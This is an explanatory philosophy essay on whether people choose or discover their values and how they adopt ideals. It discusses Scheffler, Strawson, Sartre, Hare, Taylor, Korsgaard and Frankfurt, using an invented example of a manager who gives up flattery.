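# Whether values are chosen or discovered, and how far a person can adopt values as ideals

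## What it means to choose a value or to discover one

People sometimes say they chose their values, as when someone decides to put family before work. They also say they discovered them, as when someone realises after years in a well-paid job that he had wanted to teach all along. Philosophers disagree about which description is nearer the truth. Some hold that people choose their basic values and that nothing settles the choice in advance. Others hold that a person's values come from what he already cares about, which he cannot change simply by deciding to. Normative realists think that some things are worth caring about regardless of anyone's attitudes, and that people therefore discover values roughly as they discover other facts. Another view, which combines choice and discovery, holds that people have many reasons they did not make, but that when those reasons don't settle what to do,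 a person's own commitment can create another.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "value". Here, a person's value is something he treats as important for its own sake, over time, in his feelings, deliberation and actions. Several simpler attitudes resemble valuing, and a claim about choice may be true of one and false of another.

### Wanting, caring, valuing and judging valuable

The simplest of these attitudes is desire. A person may idly want to flick away a crumb and not mind if the desire disappears. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, uses this example to distinguish wanting from caring. Someone who cares about a thing wants it and is also committed to continuing to want it.

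Valuing is more complex. In "Valuing", the opening essay of *Equality and Tradition* (2010), Samuel Scheffler asks what it is to value something, as opposed to wanting it, wanting to want it, or thinking it valuable. His answer, which he restates in the lectures *The Afterlife* (2012), is that valuing is a syndrome of connected attitudes and dispositions. It normally has these parts:

- a belief that the thing is valuable or worthwhile;
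- a susceptibility to a range of emotions about the thing, depending on the circumstances;
- a disposition to experience those emotions as merited;
- a disposition to treat certain facts about the thing as reasons for action when deciding what to do.

*Valuing and Believing Valuable* (Kubala 2017) illustrates the list with opera. Someone who values going to the opera thinks it is worthwhile. She is ecstatic at the finale of *Götterdämmerung* and disappointed when bad weather cancels a performance. She is not embarrassed at being moved, and she gives the opera some priority when she plans her time. Scheffler describes the sense that an emotion is merited as a way of experiencing the emotion, which need not be a separate belief about one's feelings. To the opera-goer, a cancelled performance seems to deserve disappointment.

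The parts of valuing tend to strengthen and weaken together. Scheffler imagines people who know that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after their own deaths, and suggests that many of their projects would come to matter less to them. A cancer researcher might see weaker reasons to carry on, lose her eagerness for the work, and begin to doubt that it was worthwhile. Scheffler concedes that nobody can verify such conjectures. But if he is right, how much a person values something can change a good deal in response to news, without her deciding anything.

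Judging a thing valuable is only one item on Scheffler's list, and people often do it without the rest. Kubala cites Sigrún Svavarsdóttir's example of a reader who judges the Icelandic sagas valuable but has no emotional or motivational investment in them. Some philosophers had denied this gap. Michael Smith identified valuing with believing valuable. Gary Watson equated valuing with judging good in his early work, but in 1987 he acknowledged that this was a mistake, since judging a thing good does not always move a person to act. The gap exists because people can judge far more things valuable than they have the time or feeling to value. Thomas Nagel, reviewing Scheffler's later book *One Life to Lead* in the London Review of Books (2026), quotes him making a similar point: a person can recognise the value of any number of things but "cannot value everything".

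Kubala, unlike Scheffler, thinks that a person can also value something without believing it valuable. His invented character Rafael believes that professional sport is a waste of time. Then he spends the summer of the 2008 European football championship in Munich, where he starts watching matches and reading about the players. He is deeply disappointed when Germany loses the final, and he thinks his disappointment is appropriate. Asked whether following football is worthwhile, he still says no, but Kubala concludes that he values it. A defender of Scheffler can reply that Rafael must have the belief without acknowledging it. This reply has some force, because feeling that an emotion is deserved is hard to distinguish from dimly believing that its object deserves it. But Kubala points out that Rafael's new feelings and habits would be the only grounds for attributing the belief to him. On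 either reading, Rafael has come to value something that he never decided to value and would have denied valuing.

Philosophers also disagree about whether caring is the same as valuing. *Five Theses About Caring* argues that to care is to value and that some animals care. Frankfurt could not accept both claims, since he thinks that only creatures able to step back from their own desires can do more than want. Scheffler treats caring and valuing as different but related, and sets the differences aside in his lectures.

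### What an ideal is

An ideal is a picture of a way to be or to live that a person tries to live up to but may fall short of. The classic discussion is P. F. Strawson's *Social Morality and Individual Ideal* (1961), whose examples include self-effacing devotion to duty, personal honour, ascetic retreat, power, refined luxury, and closeness to nature. Such ideals conflict within one person as well as between people. The same man may think at one time that only a life of service would satisfy him, and at another that only a life of action would. Strawson says the man's outlook may change, even from one hour to the next, with his age, his surroundings, what he has been reading, and his physical state.

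Strawson considers two ways of playing down the conflict between a person's ideals. The first is to say that the conflicting pictures are fragments of one large harmonious ideal, which the person sees whole in his calmer moments. Strawson allows that a few exceptional people may have an ideal like that, but thinks it is rarer than people pretend. The second is to say that most people's lives are much steadier than their imaginations, and Strawson agrees. A person can feel the pull of a dozen ideals, but usually one of them, or some unsteady balance between them, shows in what he does. He may even hope that other people will live by the ideals he has passed over.

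Strawson says that people "make for themselves" these pictures, but also that the pictures captivate them and hold them captive. He is firmer about social morality, the rules and mutual claims that make life in a community possible, where he thinks philosophers have exaggerated the role of choice. Members of a community mostly acknowledge claims on them, but it does not follow that each of them has consciously adopted the principles behind those claims. Most people acquired these principles by training, in communities that they had only a limited choice about joining. So if choice has a large role anywhere in Strawson's account, it is with ideals.

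A person can feel drawn to an ideal without adopting it. To adopt an ideal is to take it as a standard for one's own conduct, whether or not one's feelings and desires yet follow. Judging that one ought to be a certain way is not enough either. Riggle, in *Personal Ideals as Metaphors*, says he might think he should be meek and kind while the ideal of irreverence draws him irresistibly. He defines a personal ideal as a way of regarding oneself, aspirationally, as something that one believes one is not, or not fully. The literature contains more than one account of why this need not be self-deception. Velleman (2002), in *Motivation by Ideal*, compares acting on an ideal to make-believe. In his example, a beginner in a martial arts class bows, wears the ritual clothes and calls everyone "Sir" and "Ma'am" from the first evening. At first he is only playing at belonging to a venerable tradition,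 but most students who keep it up come to mean it. Riggle objects that a person absorbed in make-believe has to put his actual traits and commitments out of mind. He instead compares an ideal to a metaphor, through which a person can see himself as he is in a new light.

### Two questions about deciding

The question "Can a person choose his values?" combines two questions, one psychological and one normative. The psychological question is whether a person can come to value something by deciding to. The normative question is whether deciding to value something makes it worth valuing, or gives the person reasons he did not have before.

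An account of what it is to value something leaves open the question of what is valuable. In *Death Afterlife Justice and Value*, an interview with Richard Marshall, Scheffler says he has tried to explain what it is for someone to value a thing, but not what it is for a thing to have value. His account rules out the idea that valuing is just a kind of desire or just a kind of belief, but it is compatible with many views about what is valuable.

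The two questions can also have different answers. If a man could make himself value his neighbour's humiliation overnight, so that he delighted in each new embarrassment and felt that the delight was fitting, most people would still deny that he now had any good reason to humiliate his neighbour. Conversely, someone who promises to visit a friend in hospital has a reason to go from that moment, even though his feelings about hospitals have not changed. Voluntarism about values is the view that an act of will can make something valuable for a person or give that person reasons. It answers the normative question, so a voluntarist can admit that feelings are slow to change.

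### Three things "discovered" can mean

The philosopher G. E. Moore wrote of goodness as something a person sees. Iris Murdoch's *The Idea of Perfection*, in The Yale Review, describes how his critics replaced vision with movement as the image of moral life, because they held that judgments of value depend on the individual's will and choice. The contrast is useful, but people who say they discovered a value may mean any of three things.

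People who say they discovered a value may mean that they found a fact about the world, for instance that a craft they had thought trivial is worth a lifetime's attention. They can still choose which values to pursue, as a student can choose music over medicine without choosing that music is worth pursuing. Scheffler adds, in the passages that Nagel discusses, that people want to submit to "needs and requirements we did not invent". Someone who takes up the violin, for example, does not decide what playing it well requires.

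They may mean instead that they found a fact about themselves. A woman may learn from her distress at a quarrel how much her brother matters to her, and she can then choose to make peace with him without having chosen that he should matter. It is not obvious what sort of fact she has found. *Do you believe in Deep Down?* (Jahn and Beck, 2023) describes Barak, who for years worked at his relationship with Abby, shared her ups and downs and gave weight to her needs. He then falls into a serious depression and does almost none of this, yet he sincerely says that he still values the relationship. On what Jahn and Beck call the surface-account, valuing something is the same as having enough of the characteristic dispositions in conduct, feeling and deliberation, so Barak has stopped valuing the relationship. On the layer-account, valuing is an underlying mental state that represents the thing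 as valuable and causes those dispositions, so Barak may be right about himself. On the surface-account, he can find out what he values by looking at the pattern of his life, which Abby can see as well as he can, whereas on the layer-account that pattern is only evidence and can mislead.

Finally, people who say they discovered a value may mean that they found out what they would value after reflection. David Lewis, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), proposed that values are exactly the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. He then has to say who "we" are and which conditions count as ideal. Idealising subjectivists similarly hold that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value. For example, someone might conclude that she would value quiet above promotion if she were better informed and thought more clearly. She can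 choose to seek quiet, but she does not choose what her better-informed self would value.

These kinds of discovery are hard to separate in practice. According to Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, the standard way to identify basic value is to get clear on what an object is like and then see whether one responds to it, in feeling and motivation, in a way that gives one at least a vicarious experience of valuing it for its own sake. A person who does this is examining both the object and herself, so when she reports a discovery, we cannot tell from her report alone which of the two she has learned about.

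### An invented example: the manager who flatters

In this invented case, a manager has flattered people for years. She tells her staff that weak reports are strong and her superiors that their plans are sound. A project she praised throughout fails badly, and someone who worked on it asks why she never said anything. That evening she decides to adopt candour as an ideal and to tell people what she thinks of their work from now on. The next morning a colleague shows her a poor draft. She resists the usual urge to praise it and says what is wrong. Afterwards she feels rude and not at all proud.

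By Scheffler's list, she is part of the way to valuing candour. She believes it is worthwhile, and she now treats the fact that a remark would be flattery as a reason not to make it. But her emotions have not changed to match, and embarrassment is what seems merited to her when she has been blunt. Some parts of valuing are easier to change by decision than others. She may also still admire the gracious host who makes everyone feel clever, as Strawson would expect.

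Philosophers who hold any of the four views could accept this description and still disagree about what happened that evening. Someone who thinks people choose their values would say that her decision made candour one of her values and needed no earlier value or reason behind it. Someone who traces values to caring would say that the decision bound her only because she already cared about something her flattery was damaging, perhaps her staff's trust. A realist would say that candour was worth caring about even during the years when she flattered people, and that she has finally recognised this. A philosopher who thinks commitment creates some reasons would say that her existing reasons did not settle the choice between candour and her old tact, and that committing herself to candour gave her a new reason for it.

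## The view that values are chosen

The best-known argument that people choose their values comes from *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946), by the French existentialist Jean-Paul Sartre. He starts with the example of a paper-knife. Its maker knew what it was for before he made it, so its essence (its defining purpose and design) came before its existence. Believers in a creator think of human beings in much the same way. Eighteenth-century atheists gave up the creator but kept the idea of a shared human nature, and Sartre thinks they should have given up both. He argues that if nobody designed human beings, a person exists first and then defines himself by what he does.

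Sartre concludes that people cannot explain their conduct by a fixed human nature or justify it by values that existed before them. He criticises the French professors who, around 1880, wanted to drop God but leave unchanged the duties to be honest and to bring up one's children. He says that without a perfect mind to think it, no good exists before human choice.

This step is open to doubt. Plenty of atheists think that cruelty would be bad whatever anyone chose, and Sartre says little to change their minds. But the lecture contains another argument that doesn't depend on atheism, and Sartre ends by saying that even God's existence would make no difference. If an angel orders Abraham to sacrifice his son, Abraham still has to decide whether it is an angel and whether the order is meant for him. Sartre also describes a Jesuit he met while he was a prisoner. The man had lost his father as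 a child, lived on charity at school, been unhappy in love and failed his military examination at twenty-two. He took all this as a sign that God wanted him for the religious life. Sartre points out that the man could as easily have concluded that he should become a carpenter or a revolutionary, so he himself decided what his failures meant.

### The student

Sartre's main example is a pupil who came to him for advice during the war. The pupil's elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and the pupil wanted to avenge him. His father was inclined to collaborate and was quarrelling with his mother, who now lived only for her remaining son. The pupil could leave for England and join the Free French, or stay and help his mother to live. Staying was sure to do her good, whereas leaving would serve a far larger cause but he might get stuck in a Spanish camp on the way or end up filling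 in forms in an office.

Sartre argues that neither Christian doctrine nor Kant's ethics can settle the student's choice. Christian doctrine requires him to love his neighbour and take the harder road, but it doesn't specify which neighbour, or which road is harder. Kant's ethics forbids treating people merely as means, but the student risks treating the soldiers who fight for him that way if he stays, and his mother if he goes.

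The student then proposed to trust his feelings and stay if he loved his mother enough to give up everything else. Sartre replies that the student can't measure his love before acting on it, because only staying would show that it was strong enough. Nor does Sartre think advice can settle the choice, since a person who picks an adviser already has a fair idea of what he will hear. A priest in the resistance and a priest who collaborated would have told the student different things. Sartre told him, "You are free, therefore choose, that is to say, invent."

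Sartre probably overstates the point about feelings. The student had lived with his mother for years, and how he had treated her was some evidence of how much she mattered to him. But he could hardly tell from that whether she mattered more than the war.

The wider argument shows that nobody can leave all judgment to an authority, because he must first judge that the authority deserves trust. It does not show that his judgment creates the value. A doctor has to decide for herself which of two conflicting scans to believe, but her decision doesn't determine whether the patient has a tumour. To conclude that each person invents values, Sartre needs the further claim that there is nothing for these judgments to get right. The student's case makes that claim tempting, because none of the standards he tries settles what he should do.

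Critics told Sartre that on his view it doesn't matter what anyone chooses. He answers that a person always faces a definite situation and can't avoid taking some attitude to it, since refusing to choose is also a choice. He compares moral choice to painting, where nobody can say in advance what picture an artist ought to paint, and nobody calls the finished picture irresponsible for that reason. He also thinks that whoever chooses a way of living holds it up as right for everyone, so a man who marries endorses monogamy for all of humanity. He allows some criticism of other people's choices. In his view, someone who blames his passions for his actions, or says that his values were forced on him, is deceiving himself about his freedom.

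### Hare's decisions of principle

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare reached a similar conclusion by studying moral language and how people learn principles. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he compares moral education with learning to drive. A learner is taught to always signal before slowing down. One day a child leaps in front of the car, and he keeps both hands on the wheel instead of signalling. From then on, he accepts the rule with an exception for emergencies. Hare calls this a decision of principle because, by deciding what to do once, the driver has also decided how to act in similar cases.

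A person can make a decision of principle without already having a principle to apply. Hare imagines a man who can foresee every effect of every action open to him but has no principles. The man can still choose. If he can then say which effects he was seeking and which he was avoiding, he has started to form a principle by choosing.

Hare thinks that all moral justification ends in decisions like this. A person asked to defend an action can cite its effects or the principle behind it. If asked to defend the principle, he can describe what happens when people follow it. If the questions continue, he'll eventually have to describe a whole way of life. Nobody can do this completely, though Hare thinks the great religions have come nearest. If someone did, and the questioner still asked why he should live that way, there would be nothing left to tell him, and he would have to decide for himself.

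Hare denies that such a decision is arbitrary, because it takes account of everything that could bear on it. He says that calling it unfounded would be like calling a complete description of the universe unfounded because no further fact supports it. This answers the charge that the decision is ignorant or careless, but it is less convincing against the charge that nothing favours one decision over the other, because Hare also holds that facts alone never entail an "ought". Two people could therefore understand the same complete description correctly and decide in opposite ways.

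Hare left basic principles to a person's decision mainly in 1952, and his later work left much less to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* traces the change through an example from his 1963 book *Freedom and Reason*. A man who owes money wants to put his own debtor in prison. If he says that he ought to do it, he accepts a principle under which his creditor ought to imprison him, and he is unlikely to want that. In 1963 Hare admitted that a "fanatic" could escape the argument by caring more about an ideal of severity than about his own freedom. By 1981 he argued that anyone who makes moral judgments rationally must give equal weight to everybody's preferences, and that an ideal counts only as one more preference. A person could still decline to make moral judgments at all.

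### Taylor's objection to radical choice

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argues that Sartre's example of the student shows the opposite of what Sartre wanted. Taylor is criticizing the idea of radical choice, a choice of basic values that rests on no prior value or reason. "Responsibility for Self" (1976) starts by distinguishing two ways of assessing one's desires. A simple weigher only works out how to get more of what he wants, for example by putting off lunch so that he can swim first. A strong evaluator judges the desires themselves as worthy or unworthy, and might refuse to run away, despite wanting to, because running would be cowardly. Taylor thinks that normal human beings are strong evaluators.

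He then turns to the student, who is in anguish because his mother and his country both have a serious claim on him. If the student's own choice had created those claims, he could end the dilemma at any moment by declaring that one of them no longer held. He could also create an agonising dilemma about whether to go out for an ice cream, and then cancel it. He can do neither, so the claims must have had weight before he chose.

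Taylor next considers a case without conflicting obligations. A man with an ailing mother and no war to fight is deciding whether to stay with her or take a holiday on the Riviera. Plainly he ought to stay. Taylor asks how a radical choice could have produced the judgment "I owe it to my mother". Perhaps the man thinks about the two options and finds himself unpacking his suitcase, but then it's doubtful that he chose anything. Perhaps, as he thinks, it becomes clearer to him that he owes it to her. In that case he has recognized an obligation, not created one by choosing. Or the feeling that he owes it to her may suddenly come over him, which is not a choice either.

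A defender could say that the man consults only his preferences. Then he is a simple weigher, and when he calls staying "the path of duty" he is presenting what he happened to want as a duty. The defender could say instead that the man chooses without regard to any preference or to anything attractive in either option. Taylor finds it hard to see how that would be a choice rather than an inexplicable movement.

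He also finds values in Sartre's theory that Sartre doesn't present as choices he could have made differently. Sartre treats the student's decision as far more important than a choice of dessert, and he admires people who face their freedom honestly more than those who hide from it.

A defender of Sartre could say that the student chose long ago to be a devoted son and a patriot, and is now living with the result. But Sartre insists that a coward can always stop being a coward, so an old choice should hold the student only for as long as he renews it. He could still end the dilemma just by deciding to. Hare has a better explanation, because he expects people to feel the force of principles they learned as children, long before they make decisions of their own. On his account, the student's upbringing could have given both claims their weight, but then the student did not choose that weight.

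Taylor's argument doesn't settle what gives the two claims their weight. The student may feel his mother's claim because he loves her, or because sons really do owe something to mothers in her position. Taylor also accepts that the student may finally have to commit to one option without any sense that it is better. Sartre can agree with him about that, but they disagree about how the two claims came to matter.

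Taylor thinks people partly shape their values by putting them into words, although the words can still be false to what they sense is important. In his example, a man who struggles with overeating sees the struggle as one between dignity and degradation, until someone persuades him to think of it as a matter of cholesterol and long-term enjoyment. He may still refuse the same cakes, but his wish to refuse them has become a different wish. So people are responsible for their basic values, whether or not they chose them, because they can always re-examine them.

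### Choosing for reasons and choosing for none

Taylor's argument points to a more general difficulty. Someone might say that the manager who decided, after years of flattery, to adopt candour as an ideal chose it as a basic value. But if she chose it because flattery had lost her the trust of her staff, she already valued their trust, and candour was not basic. She may have chosen to value trust as well, but the same question arises about her reason for that choice, and it keeps arising until the explanation reaches something she did not choose or chose for no reason.

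If a person adopts a value for no reason, it is hard to distinguish this from taking one of several identical tins off a shelf. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this picking, and contrasted it with choosing. *Picking vs. Choosing*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, quotes their definition of choosing, in which a person takes one option because of "the differences in one's preferences" over the options. Ullmann-Margalit cites Leibniz for the older idea that no one can choose between absolutely indifferent things, because choice needs some reason. She also warns against assuming that picking is always trivial. People pick when their reasons are evenly balanced, which can happen even when a great deal is at stake. So the importance of a decision about how to live does not show that the person chose rather than picked.

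Merely picking a basic value gives a person no reason to keep it when it becomes uncomfortable. Suppose a manager picks candour as she might pick a tin. After criticising a poor draft, she feels rude and wonders whether to go back to her old ways. Her pick gives her no reason to stay candid, and she could pick again. The philosopher Ruth Chang holds a more limited view, on which a commitment can create reasons, but only where a person's other reasons have run out.

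The dilemma rules out only the claim that choices made for reasons could account for all of a person's values. People often take up a value for the sake of others they already have, as the manager may have done, and may later come to hold it for its own sake. Agnes Callard has raised a related dilemma about whether people can create themselves.

### The project as something lived

An existentialist can reply that the dilemma rests on a mistaken picture of choice, in which a person who has no values yet decides one day to adopt some. Sartre did not think anyone had ever been in that position. He says that when a man decides to join a party, write a book or marry, his conscious decision usually expresses "a prior and more spontaneous decision" that has already made him who he is. In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), which Taylor quotes, Sartre calls this basic choice absurd, in the sense that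 all of a person's reasons come into being through it. On his view, it therefore makes no sense to ask what reason the person had for making it.

The basic choice, which Sartre calls a project, shows in a person's whole way of living. The manager's flattery may have been part of a project of being liked by everyone. She could have had this project without ever deciding on it, and it would explain why certain facts, such as a colleague looking anxious, struck her as reasons. She would not have picked the project on any particular date, so the comparison with tins on a shelf would seem out of place.

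The reply avoids one version of the dilemma by giving up much of what people mean by "chosen". Someone who chooses a holiday knows that she is choosing, has alternatives in mind and can say when she decided. The manager could do none of this with her project. She might learn about it only by noticing whom she flattered and when, which is how people often discover what they value. Sartre would still call the project chosen, because it is her own doing, she has to answer for it and she could live differently. But people also have to answer for careless habits they never chose.

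The dilemma returns when we consider that she could live differently. She may have reasons for giving up the project of being liked, but Sartre holds that her reasons come from that project, so it would have to give her reasons to abandon it. That can happen, as when she sees that flattery makes people despise her, but then she is still trying to be liked. If she breaks with the project altogether, nothing in it can explain why she turned to candour instead of, say, open contempt for her staff.

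### Korsgaard on endorsement and identity

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard gives choice a smaller role. In her 1992 Tanner Lectures, *The Sources of Normativity*, she argues that human beings need reasons because they can step back from their impulses. A dog that wants to chase something chases it, but a person can ask whether her desire is a reason to act. While she is asking, the desire alone can't settle the matter. Korsgaard concludes that to call a desire a reason is to say that it survives this reflection and that the person endorses acting on it.

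It is hard to explain how the person decides what to endorse. Korsgaard rejects the realist answer that the person simply sees that the desire or its object is worthwhile, because if the desire gets its authority from something else, we can ask where that thing gets its own authority. Following Kant, she treats this as a problem about a free will. A free will must act on some law or principle, since otherwise it acts for no reason, but nothing outside the will may impose that law. Yet until the will has a law, it has no reason to adopt one law over another. This problem is very similar to the dilemma about basic values.

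Kant's solution is that a free will needs only to act on principles it could will as laws, and Korsgaard accepts that this requirement comes from the nature of the will. But she sees that it leaves a great deal open. A person might treat every passing desire as a reason, consider only the interests of her own life, or act on principles that all rational beings could agree to. Each of these is a law of some kind, and which one the person adopts depends on how she thinks of herself.

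Korsgaard calls such a self-conception a practical identity. It is a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living and her actions worth doing (quoted in Spanish in *"Practical Identity" and Morality According to Korsgaard*). Someone who thinks of herself as a nurse in this sense has reason to stay with a frightened patient after her shift ends. She still wants to go home, but as a nurse she doesn't endorse acting on that wish tonight.

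This describes ordinary decisions better than Sartre does. The nurse's endorsement is her own act, and her identity gives her something to judge by, so she isn't merely picking. But how did she come by that identity? If she chose to value herself as a nurse because she was already someone who cared for the sick, the choice rested on an earlier identity. If she chose it for no reason, she merely picked the identity. And if she never chose it, as people don't choose to be someone's daughter, then at least one of her basic values was not chosen.

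Korsgaard tries to stop the regress by finding an identity that nobody can do without. People may give up being nurses, but they can't act without some conception of themselves that gives them reasons. They need one because they are human, that is, because they reflect. Korsgaard concludes that "you must value your own humanity if you are to act at all", and infers from this that human beings are valuable.

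If this argument works, it stops the regress at a value that the person did not choose, since anyone who acts is already committed to it. So Korsgaard avoids the dilemma by giving up the claim that people choose their most basic value. The argument also may not work. Even if a person must rely on her capacity to reflect whenever she acts, she can still wonder whether that capacity is valuable or merely unavoidable. A realist will add that it doesn't follow that humanity is valuable from the fact that everyone must treat it as valuable.

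In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, Thomas Nagel (1996) asks how the reflective self, on Korsgaard's view, determines what its reasons are. Valuing humanity would rule out some courses for Sartre's student, such as betraying his neighbours to the Germans, but it would not settle whether he should stay or go. He can endorse staying as a son or going as a Frenchman. He did not choose either identity from nothing, because both already matter to him. Korsgaard notes that her account is close to Harry Frankfurt's, which starts from what a person finds he cares about.

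## The view that values are given by what a person cares about

Sartre thought that his student, torn between his mother and the Free French, had to invent an answer. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt would have told him to find out which of them he loved more. In two lectures at Stanford in April 2004, Frankfurt argues that all of people's reasons come from what they care about, and that they can't choose what they care about most. He agrees with Sartre that nothing is important independently of human beings, but he thinks that people's own wills have limits, which they have to discover.

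### From wanting to caring

Like Korsgaard, Frankfurt starts from the human ability to step back from a desire and approve of it or reject it. He argues that a desire gives a person a reason to act only if the person accepts it as their own, which he calls identifying with it. Some philosophers hold instead that any desire gives a person at least a weak reason to satisfy it. In reply, Frankfurt imagines that he suddenly wants to kill his beloved son, and that firing his pistol would do it. He thinks he has no reason at all to shoot, because he rejects the desire and refuses to count it when he decides what to do. He thinks it would be absurd to say that he has a small reason to shoot, which larger reasons outweigh.

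A person can identify with a desire or trait that he did nothing to produce. Aristotle held that people are responsible for their character partly because their voluntary acts helped form it. Frankfurt thinks that how a trait was formed matters much less than what the person does with it. Someone who is generous by luck or upbringing makes his generosity his own by willingly acting on it. Sartre could count a trait as a person's own only if he held that the person had chosen it.

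Someone can also identify with a desire without caring about its object, as with an idle wish to flick away a crumb. Someone who cares about a goal would consider it a lapse to let the desire for it fade, and would try to revive it. Caring therefore connects what a person wants at different times. For example, a woman who cares about learning Greek tries to make sure that she will still want to learn it when the grammar gets dull.

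### The regress of importance

Frankfurt concludes that whatever is important to a person is either something he cares about for itself or something that affects what he cares about. Some things, such as who wins the American League batting title, matter to a person only because he cares about them. Vitamins were important to the ancient Greeks, who knew nothing about them, because the Greeks cared about health and couldn't be healthy without them. In a footnote, Frankfurt says his view could also include what a person would care about if he were properly acquainted with it.

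Many people will object that some things are important whether or not anyone cares about them. Frankfurt answers with a regress argument:

1. If everything would be exactly the same with a thing as without it, the thing is not important.
2. Some differences are trivial, so a thing is important only if it makes an important difference.
3. To know whether a thing is important, a person must therefore already know whether the difference it makes is important, and the same question arises about that difference.

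A further judgment about what is important leads to more of these questions. Frankfurt thinks that only facts about what people care about can end them.

Frankfurt's regress argument shows only that things cannot all get their importance from their effects, which few realists deny. A realist can say that agony is important in itself, so nobody needs to ask what further difference it makes. Frankfurt then has to explain why caring can end the regress and agony can't. He says that people have no rational criteria for telling what is inherently important, whereas what someone cares about is a plain matter of fact. This is a separate claim that the regress argument does not establish.

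If Frankfurt is right, people can't work out what they should care about until they know what they do care about. Yet people who wonder how to live usually start by asking what they should care about. Someone who set aside all his convictions to consider that question neutrally would have no basis for judging the answers. Hare thought that a man without principles could still choose, and so begin to form some. Frankfurt could agree that such a man might choose something, but deny that he could work out what was worth choosing.

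Judgments about value and morality don't settle what a person is to care about. People can't care about everything they judge valuable, and someone who knew exactly what morality required would still have to settle how much to care about it.

### Love as a source of reasons

For Frankfurt, what a person should care about depends on what he does care about. It is up to him in that sense, but not in the sense that he can change his deepest cares just by deciding to.

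Frankfurt's main example is love, which he defines as an involuntary concern for the existence and good of a particular thing. He distinguishes it from romance and infatuation. The lover cares about the thing for its own sake and wouldn't accept a substitute, however similar. The lover also identifies with it, and so benefits when it flourishes and suffers when something harms it. People can love traditions, ways of life and ideals in this way, as well as other people.

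Frankfurt argues that people can love something without first seeing that it is valuable, though he accepts that love sometimes arises in the way some philosophers describe, from seeing a thing's value. Parents usually find their children valuable because they love them, and some parents love children in whom they see no particular merit. A father who loves his daughter doesn't have to work out whether her need for help is a reason to help her, because treating it as a reason is part of loving her.

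Frankfurt says the same about staying alive. Most people take the fact that something would save their lives as a reason to do it, without first asking why they should go on living. Frankfurt disagrees with Bernard Williams, who thought that people's projects give them a reason to go on living. Frankfurt thinks people want worthwhile projects because they already intend to go on living and would rather not be bored.

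Lovers, like addicts, can't help being moved. But an addict may give in against his will, while a lover endorses his love and wouldn't try to end it. Frankfurt therefore treats love as a case of volitional necessity, in which a person can't bring himself to will certain things and doesn't want to remove that limit.

### The unthinkable

David Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Frankfurt agrees that this preference involves no contradiction. But most people would call a man who had it crazy, and Frankfurt thinks this would be literally true. The man may reason as well as they do, but Frankfurt calls him volitionally irrational because he is willing to do something that they could not bring themselves to do in any circumstances. Even a man who decided after careful thought to spare the world would have something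 wrong with him, because he had treated destroying it as a real option.

People sometimes find out that an action is unthinkable for them only when they try to do it. Frankfurt uses the example of Lord Fawn, a character in the novel *The Eustace Diamonds*, and Scanlon (2002) also discusses it in *Reasons and Passions*. Lord Fawn thinks it would be a good idea to question an estate steward about his fiancée's behaviour. When he tries, all his feelings revolt against discussing such a thing with a man of that class, and he can't continue.

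Scanlon thinks Fawn's judgment about his reasons explains this. It is up to Scanlon, in the sense that it depends on his judgment, whether the prospect of broken bones counts against jumping from a moving car. But the reason is so clear that he couldn't judge otherwise. In the same way, the steward's low class strikes Fawn as a compelling reason to stop. On this account, people can feel bound because they think they see decisive reasons, and the feeling doesn't show that those reasons come from their own wills.

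Frankfurt could reply that Fawn is a poor example of someone seeing reasons, since what stops him looks like snobbery. But Scanlon's account only requires Fawn to think he has a compelling reason, even if he is wrong. Cases like this don't decide between the two accounts, because people can't choose what strikes them as a decisive reason, just as they can't choose whom to love.

### What a person can get wrong

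Frankfurt thinks there are objective truths about what a person has reason to do, although they depend on the person's own will. He calls them objective because they are outside the person's voluntary control. If a man loves his brother, he has a reason to visit when his brother is ill, and he can't remove that reason by wishing he didn't have it. Frankfurt thinks a similar lack of control explains why people take moral requirements to be independent of them. They notice that they have no choice about these requirements, and they mistake a limit in themselves for a feature of the world.

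On this view, a person who discovers his values learns something about himself, and Frankfurt describes several ways he can get it wrong. He may love both worldly success and peace of mind before he notices that pursuing one interferes with the other. He then has to find out which he loves more, and learning what each involves will often make this clear. He may also misunderstand the thing he loves, or what loving it will require of him.

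A person may also misunderstand what he himself cares about. Suppose a man believes for years that he loves scholarship. Then he is offered a post where he could do the same research without the prestige, and he finds that he does not want it. He has learned that he loved the standing more than the work. Frankfurt says that "the will is a thing as real as any reality outside us", so a person's beliefs about his own will can be false.

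Frankfurt thinks that once someone has learned all he can about himself and the things he loves, there is "nothing else to get right". Two people could reach this point and still love things that cannot exist together. Further reasoning might not help them then, and they would have to keep apart or fight. Frankfurt finds this discouraging, but he regards it as a fact of life rather than a fault in his theory.

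### Ideals and the need for limits

Frankfurt thinks people can love ideals. In his view, moral principles express an ideal of how people might live together, and people who love this ideal get angry with wrongdoers for deliberately damaging it. His account fits someone who has lived by an ideal for a long time better than someone who has just adopted one. The manager who decided to give up flattery has taken candour as her standard, but she doesn't love it yet. On Frankfurt's account, she has a reason to be candid if candour serves something she already cares about, such as her staff's trust. She may later come to love candour for itself, but not just by deciding to.

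Scanlon suspects that Frankfurt stretches the idea of love when he applies it to ideals. People don't need reasons to love a particular person, but they usually have reasons for adopting an ideal. Frankfurt explains the authority of ideals by saying that someone who betrays what he loves also betrays himself. Scanlon thinks instead that an ideal has authority over him because he sees it as valuable, and that worrying about his own integrity would be a little too self-referential. But he finds it more natural to appeal to one's own commitment with an ideal than with a person, and he admits that he can't explain why.

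Frankfurt also argues that people need ideals. *On the Necessity of Ideals* (1993) begins with the modern belief that people are freer when they have more options and fewer constraints on choosing among them. He thinks this expansion of freedom can go too far. If every option were open to a person, including changing any of his own preferences, he would have nothing to choose by except preferences that he could drop as easily as keep. Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, quotes Frankfurt's conclusion that a person with no limits on his options suffers "a diminution, or even a dissolution, of the reality of the self". Ideals prevent this by making some actions unthinkable.

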